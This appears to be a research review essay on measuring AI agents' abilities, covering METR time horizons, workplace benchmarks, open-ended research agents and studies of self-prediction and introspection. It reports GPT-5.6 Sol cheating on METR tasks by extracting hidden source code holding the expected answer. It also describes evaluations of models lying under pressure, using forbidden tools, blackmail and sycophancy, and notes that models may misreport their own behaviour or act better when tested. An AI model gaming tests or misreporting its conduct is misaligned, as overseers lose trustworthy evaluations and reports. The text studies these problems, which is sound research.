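GPT-5.6 Sol then added a new difficulty, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

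| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The estimate of a work week for Astra is therefore rougher than the estimate of two hours for GPT-5.

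Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. According to the chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview drops from about 16 hours at 50% success to about 4 hours at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% trends do. That is a reasonable answer about the speed of progress, but an employer cares about how much an agent can do reliably now. If a job requires ten steps in a row and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes the job about once in nine attempts.

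The other common criticism is that the tasks are too unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require using a limited resource efficiently, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole task. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that can do debugging that would take a person a week has plainly gained an ability an employer could use, even though an hour-long task on METR's scale isn't equivalent to an hour of office work.

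### Professional and computer work

Other tests start from what people do for a living. OpenAI published these scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

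Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* describes the broadest of these tests, a set of 1,490 professional tasks from 55 fields that a Berkeley team built with more than 250 people from the industries concerned. In the team's first runs, the strongest combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 26.2% of the tasks. The average over all combinations on the hardest tier was 2.6%. Astra's 59.3% is a big improvement on a model from April, but OpenAI's overall figure doesn't show how much of it came from the hardest tier.

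On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Unfinished tasks can earn partial credit, so the share of tasks that Astra completed may be a good deal lower than its reported score of 72.6%.

AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, a company that sells software for linking other programs. OpenAI's table and a post by Zapier's Wade Foster, reproduced by eChai Ventures, both give Astra 41.4%. They differ on Sol, which has 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 28.8% in Foster's post, possibly because the settings differed. Astra's gain over Sol is about 23 points using OpenAI's figure and 13 using Foster's.

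These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how a competent person would do. A professional might pass nearly all of Agents' Last Exam in her own field and almost nothing outside it. Epoch AI made a more direct comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch sets for employees. None of the six met it, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general index of ability. Epoch is a single research group and chose the standard itself, but this is better evidence about employment than another benchmark score because somebody needed the work.

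### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI has far more data of this kind, since its researchers hand tasks to coding agents all day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often the agents succeed on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

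Performance improved rapidly over seven months, but it is still far below what METR's tests suggest. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with the tasks treated as three and six hours long, gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is around forty hours.

The fitted curve is also much flatter, and reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 17 minutes. That figure is extrapolated a long way from two points, but Naam gets nearly the same one from the company's data, with 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for researchers who gave an agent an ambiguous or impossible task. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

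Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who have never seen the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could then take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Applying the full factor of ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. The flat curve suggests that something other than length explains the rest, since length can't be the main obstacle if agents fail at one in five jobs that take a person a quarter of an hour. More likely, they lack background knowledge that the people on the project take for granted, or the request was vague.

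The kind of work matters about as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users, even though programming is what they do best in tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It describes failures in which the agent delivers apparently finished work and a person then finds mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

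Successful tasks can also involve a lot of human help. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates are approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases.

### Open-ended research

Agents do worse when nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. METR's November update included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

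In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents whole research projects to carry out. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and allowed six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers behind the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both outright.

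The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The reviewers had found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could check the balance and had been told to spend the budget. They also ignored a strict page limit.

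Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the team, acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics about rapid AI progress, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Those collaborators still dispute whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea. A reader of the essay adds that poor time budgeting and poor judgement about when work is good enough may be failings of the harness, OpenClaw, more than of the model. That could well explain the unspent money, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the decision to abandon a good idea because of bad data.

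Agents can fall behind people as a project grows, even when the work has a clear score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human work, most of which goes on ideas that fail. It gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt and calculated the budget at which hiring a person becomes better value, which ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Models have improved since then, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

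### Why researchers single out lasting learning

Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after training has ended. A new bookkeeper has to ask about a supplier's odd invoices once or twice, but after a month she handles them without thinking. A month of invoices doesn't change a model with fixed weights. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories reflects this lack of continual learning.

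A model can still keep experience outside its weights, most simply in the context window. Models have become very good at finding things there. On a test of retrieving the right one of eight similar items from a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for Sol. But the context eventually fills up, and the program has to discard or shorten something.

Notes are the usual remedy. Codex used to summarise a long session whenever the context was full, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. With Astra, it can keep running notes and search the earlier text for anything they omit. This should work well for facts, including the supplier's odd invoices, but it is less obvious that it works for skill. A beginner who spent every morning reading an experienced editor's advice on cutting a chapter would still take quite some time to learn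 to do it well.

Retraining changes the weights, but it is slow and expensive, it can damage abilities the model already had, and a developer can't put one client's confidential files into a model that serves everybody.

METR's time horizon deliberately excludes learning on the job. Its tasks need no prior knowledge of a project, and METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A model could therefore have a time horizon of a full work week and be no better at a job in June than it was in January, while a human colleague became several times faster.

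The six-day research project suggests that storage alone might not be enough, although two runs in one harness can't settle the point. The agents had tools that reviewed their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents had this criticism on record but made little use of it. They added caveats and carried on with the same unpromising work, so a better memory wouldn't obviously have helped.

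A direct test would be to have an agent work in one office for a month, keeping any notes it likes, and then compare its work in the second month with that of a fresh copy of the same model. The difference would be what the agent had learned, and one could measure a new employee's progress the same way. If the notes gave the agent most of the benefit that a person gets from a month's experience, fixed weights would matter much less than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose.

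### Paid work and labour data

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as requiring both autonomy and better results than people get in most paid work. The company's own figures show that agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in AI research without help, even though this is the work it most wants to automate. That is evidence against autonomy. The figures are weaker evidence about how agents compare with people, because nobody has published how often a researcher would succeed at the same requests, some of which may be impossible.

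By October, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This shows that agents make researchers much more productive, but not that agents could do the work without them. Researchers would presumably also give up several colleagues to keep their computers, which can't do the research alone.

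Employment figures for the whole economy are an even less direct measure of whether AI meets the definition. Hiring may fall because of interest rates, or because companies hired too many people a few years earlier. Even if AI is the cause, employers may have accepted worse work because it was cheap. Steady employment is equally weak evidence that AI falls short, since firms reorganise slowly and the law requires a human signature on some kinds of work.

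Great ability can also have little effect on such data because the parts of a job that AI can't do limit the time it saves. If AI makes half of a job a hundred times faster but can't help with the other half, the job still takes just over half as long as before. The worker is about twice as productive and remains essential. Kapoor and his co-authors expect something similar in AI research if judgement remains a bottleneck.

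Changes in measures of output also have competing explanations. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

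Labour data could be more informative about a single occupation. If translation firms, for instance, delivered the same amount and quality of work with a tenth of the staff, that would be strong evidence that AI could do most of a translator's job. Researchers would also need to know how many hours people still spent correcting the AI's output, which ordinary employment statistics don't record.

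## Whether models can predict their own behaviour and limits

An agent saves less time if somebody has to check everything it delivers. A good employee reduces this checking by flagging the parts she is unsure of. She can do this because she has a fair idea of what she knows, when she is likely to fail and which bad habits she has. This self-knowledge is part of metacognition, one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list.

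Researchers score self-prediction by asking a model to forecast how well it will do or how it will behave, then comparing the forecast with what happens.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second will be right. If only 30 and 20 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second.

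Even then, its confidence is useful for ranking, since the answers it gave higher confidence were right more often. A model can also be well calibrated and useless for ranking. If it assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Much of the work on language models goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022). According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they found that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that training could teach several models to predict whether they knew an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of the models gave better probabilities than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best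 calibrated.

### Forecasting success on hard tasks

Models do much worse when they forecast whether they will succeed at long or difficult work. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or unclearly stated, which left 87.

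| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| **All** | **87** | **61.7%** | **9 (10.3%)** |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The expected calibration error expresses this kind of error as one number. It is the average gap between forecast and result across the rows, weighted by the number of problems in each. The gap in the top row is 47.7 points, and the weighted average is 51 points, or 0.51.

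The forecasts were better at ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would therefore have done well to start with the ones the model was most confident about.

The request may have inflated the forecasts. A model that gave itself an even chance of solving only ten problems would have had to exaggerate its chances on the rest or return fewer problems than requested. Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians also misjudge their chances and can spend years on a problem, but the researchers did not ask any mathematicians to make the same forecasts.

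Coding agents are overconfident about more ordinary work too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished code, the copy of GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance on average, but the actual success rate was 35%. The estimated and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

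These reviews barely separated working code from broken code. Given one success and one failure, GPT's reviewer rated the success higher 58% of the time, and Gemini's did so 51% of the time. Estimates made before any code existed were slightly better for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Perhaps plausible code raises the estimate even when it is wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for working and broken code about equally, so it improved calibration but didn't help rank working code above broken code.

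Overconfidence leads to bad decisions about which work to accept. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and there was a 50% chance that the model could complete it. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit. The models' decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too optimistic. In a separate test, newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

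Training can remove much of the overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for forecasts that matched the outcome of a task, and the agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

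### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model that predicts it will fail a question may be detecting its own weaknesses, or only that the question is hard for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then compared pairs of models on the questions where one said yes and the other said no. If models can predict their own limits, the one that said yes should do better on those questions.

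Models had almost no advantage in predicting their own performance once Moran and Whiting accounted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Claude's assessments of itself matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

The researchers found that mathematics had looked like an exception because reasoning models were solving the problem before saying whether they could. A prediction made this way can't help anyone decide whether the problem is worth attempting, because the model has already attempted it.

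### Models that predict themselves better than others can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test in which general knowledge about models should help little. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the response it would give, without letting it write the response. For instance, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second letter of its response, the right answer is "u".

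The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of this kind about its own behaviour.
2. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples about Llama's behaviour.
3. They asked both models to predict Llama's responses to kinds of prompts that had not appeared in the training.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was the more capable model, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% when it was given more examples. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

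Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, with no questions about itself in the training. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model works out its response internally and then identifies the property it was asked about, which would explain both results.

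The models' ability to predict their own behaviour was limited. Before the special training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

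### Habits that models can name

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to everyday self-knowledge. They trained models to show particular behaviours without ever describing those behaviours, then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to make risky choices. When asked about its attitude to choosing between two lotteries, it replied "Risk-seeking". Another model, trained on examples of insecure computer code, could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

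In a related study, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for factors such as a product's price or noise. The model could then report the weights quite accurately without seeing any of its own choices. Common sense can't explain this accuracy, because the weights were random.

It is less clear how much self-examination this takes. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a network is enough to produce the effect, which is specific to one subject area. Training on risky choices might simply strengthen the idea of risk throughout the network, which would influence both the model's choices and how it describes itself. The description would still be accurate, and would result from the training, but the model wouldn't have needed to inspect anything.

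### "Strangers to Themselves"

These experiments trained models before asking the questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) mainly tested models without such training, which is how most people use them. Its count of twelve models includes six small or medium-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice because it was tested with reasoning switched off and on.

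The nine evaluations cover different kinds of behaviour. One measures accuracy on exam questions, and another measures whether a person's age, sex or race affects decisions about things like loans. Others measure how often a model uses a forbidden tool, lies under pressure, or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. In two, the model works for an airline and a customer demands something the rules forbid. The researchers count how often the model gives in and how often it passes the customer to a person. Another puts the model in situations where it could blackmail someone.

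In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model answers 20 exam questions in each of many subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists that another option is correct. The share of correct answers the model abandons is its sycophancy rate for that subject. Blandfort and Pawar also ask the model how often it would give in, and calculate the correlation between its forecasts and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 that there is no such relationship.

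Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions did not help identify the subjects where it did. When it was given the exact questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose to 0.20. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.37.

### Taking the self out of the question

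A model could forecast its own behaviour well from general knowledge of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar check for this with a generic-subject control, in which they keep the information the same but ask about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model has private knowledge of itself, the question about "you" should produce better forecasts of its behaviour.

These are the average correlations with the behaviour of the model in question:

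| Information | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
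| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average, without asking any model | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the two questions worked about equally well. The 0.35 for other models' answers is probably partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison that took each model's forecasts separately, they correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

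Some of the evaluations are weak tests of self-knowledge because models mostly find the same exam subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy on the exams is specific to a model. In the airline tests the share is as high as 97%, so a model's failure to predict its own performance there is stronger evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. But those tests have only seven conditions each, and a model that sees only the start of a long conversation may be unable to foresee how it will go.

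### The flattering bias and the effect of scale

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models gave more favourable forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecast.

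Models sometimes denied bad behaviour more strongly when the question described it more precisely. On the test that rewards wrong answers with points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to zero when the question spelled out the behaviour. Models seem to treat "would you?" as a question about their principles and "how often would an AI assistant?" as a request for an estimate. A developer trying to predict how often a model will misbehave should therefore ask it about AI assistants in general or, better, measure a similar model.

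Larger, more capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for plain self-report was 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones, with a 95% range from −0.12 to +0.17. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest improvement. Where the leading models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models better.

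### How both sets of findings can hold

Binder and colleagues asked about a single short response, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about a rate across many situations. A model can work out its next word while reading the prompt, but its tendency to give in to users is spread over thousands of conversations, and the current one doesn't show the overall rate. A person could draw on memories of past arguments, but a model with fixed weights has none unless someone supplies a record.

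Blandfort and Pawar checked this by giving four models the kind of training Binder used. Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. In Binder's study, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy, which fits the same explanation.

Betley's models could describe a general habit, but only after training had given them a strong one. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked how that ability develops. They trained a Qwen3 model to choose products for fictional characters with random preferences. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With more training, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83,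 although nobody had trained it to describe its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose about as well without learning to describe their choices accurately. A model can therefore have a habit it can't report, and an ordinary model's habit of giving in to users may be one.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve models' predictions about themselves by training them on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

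### What the study cannot rule out

Models might know more about themselves than they report. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and training that discourages a model from admitting to bad behaviour could hide what it knows. Models may also recognise a public test and behave better in it than elsewhere. If so, their forecasts might describe their ordinary behaviour more accurately than the scores suggest. The study also used no more than low-effort reasoning.

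When models saw the exact items, their forecasts of their own behaviour added a little to what other models' behaviour predicted, with a correlation of 0.12. This could reflect some self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well.

The study compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that they know themselves less well than people do, and the comparison with people is the one that matters for AGI. People may also be poor at estimating how often they would give in during 100 arguments. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models' forecasts of their own accuracy were typically at least as good as people's.

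If an agent could look up how often it had failed at similar jobs and report the figure honestly, that would be just as useful to an employer as if it knew its weaknesses through introspection.

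## Whether models can detect their own internal states

A model that could look up its past failures could forecast its behaviour without any access to its own workings. A model's report counts as introspection only if it is true and is caused by the internal state itself rather than by general knowledge. To test for this, a researcher needs to know what state the model is in, which is hard to determine from a working network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by creating the state himself.

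### Concept injection

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers read and change. When the text is about bread, part of that pattern represents bread. Lindsey's method, concept injection, uses such patterns in five steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
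2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. This leaves the part of the pattern that is specific to bread.
3. Start an unrelated conversation and tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it. Multiply the bread pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
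5. Repeat the conversation without adding anything.

The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the injection. A run counted as a success only if the model named the concept and claimed to detect it before writing its name. The order mattered because a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

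Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of runs with the best settings, and it gave no false positives in 100 control runs. Injecting a pattern worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In one run, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its reply. With "vegetables" at high strength, it answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but mentioned the concept anyway, as when an injection of "ocean" produced this reply: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and both did better than seven other Claude models. Among those seven, the more capable models had no clear advantage. The explanation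 in step 3 helped. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" is right, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training.
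- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text that the model has written and can read back.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its state before describing it. Suppose an injection of "love" makes a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love". The answer meets the first three criteria, but it could come from a mere impulse to say the word.

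Concept injection is good evidence for the first three, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. The pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the answer "yes", so something in the network must turn an unexpected pattern into a claim of detection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say that, without mentioning injections. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the inserted word, the model more often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on rereading the conversation.

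### Hits and false alarms

Later researchers repeated the main experiment on models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used two of the largest such models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Uzay Macar and colleagues) used Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the table, a hit means that the model claimed to detect an injection after one was made. For Opus, a hit also required naming the concept.

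| Model | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, after the first stage of training only | 40–42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, as released | 11% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests suppressed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer | 54% | 0% (of 30 runs) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | About 20% | 0% (of 100 runs) |

Gemma can detect some injections after its second stage of training, although its hit rate is lower than before. The early version claimed an injection about as often when there was none, so its hits weren't evidence of detection. The released version misses most injections, but it had no false alarms in 30 runs, so its claims are evidence that an injection occurred. With only 30 runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

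Injecting anything might make a model more likely to say yes, and control runs without an injection can't rule this out. Lindsey therefore also injected concepts while asking Opus unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus didn't say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions, closer in wording to the original. Under one of the settings that worked well for detection, Qwen agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the other layers, it said yes to the question about itself more often than to any of the comparison questions, so some real detection remains after allowing for the bias.

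### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and found that the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses and was also the most common wrong guess from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If the models had partial access to the content, some wrong guesses would probably be near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

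Detecting an injected concept and identifying it also differ in timing. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but with injections at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Apparently the model first detects that something is odd, and the continuing injection may then push it towards the right word.

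This means that a model may detect an injected concept without identifying it. Even when the model names the concept correctly, it may do so only because the injection makes it talk about that concept. The results don't show that Opus 4.1 names concepts in the same way, but "apple" was also among the most common false alarms in a version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

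### Detecting oddity or monitoring oneself

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether passing Lindsey's test shows that a model can detect changes to its activations. In that test, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs, so a model that detects only that something is unusual can get full marks. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of run, in which they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

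Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's result with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B in the original two-way test, but both models also labelled many of the "obsessed" runs as injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They conclude that success in the two-way test doesn't show that a model monitors its internal states.

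Singh and colleagues have shown that "the model detects injections" is too strong a description, but it is less clear that they have shown an absence of introspection. A patient who feels strange may be aware of his own condition without knowing whether a drug or a fever caused it. They accept that a system could likewise monitor its states without knowing where they came from. More fundamentally, they require "second-order" processing, in which part of the network represents another part's state as a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passes a threshold would be accurate, but nobody would say that it reflects on itself. Answers alone can't distinguish this kind of trigger from real monitoring, so researchers have to look inside the network.

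### What happens inside the network

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features, patterns of activity that respond to particular things. "Gate" features are active when the model is undisturbed, and they push it towards answering "No". A much larger group, "evidence carriers", each respond weakly to many kinds of disturbance and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the concept when the researchers made it begin its answer with "yes", which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are separate.

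The researchers also used published snapshots of the open model OLMo to study when the ability appears. The false alarm rate stayed high after the model trained on examples of good answers. It fell to nearly zero after the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and at that stage the model also began to tell injections from control runs. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, so the ability seems to be a side effect of ordinary training.

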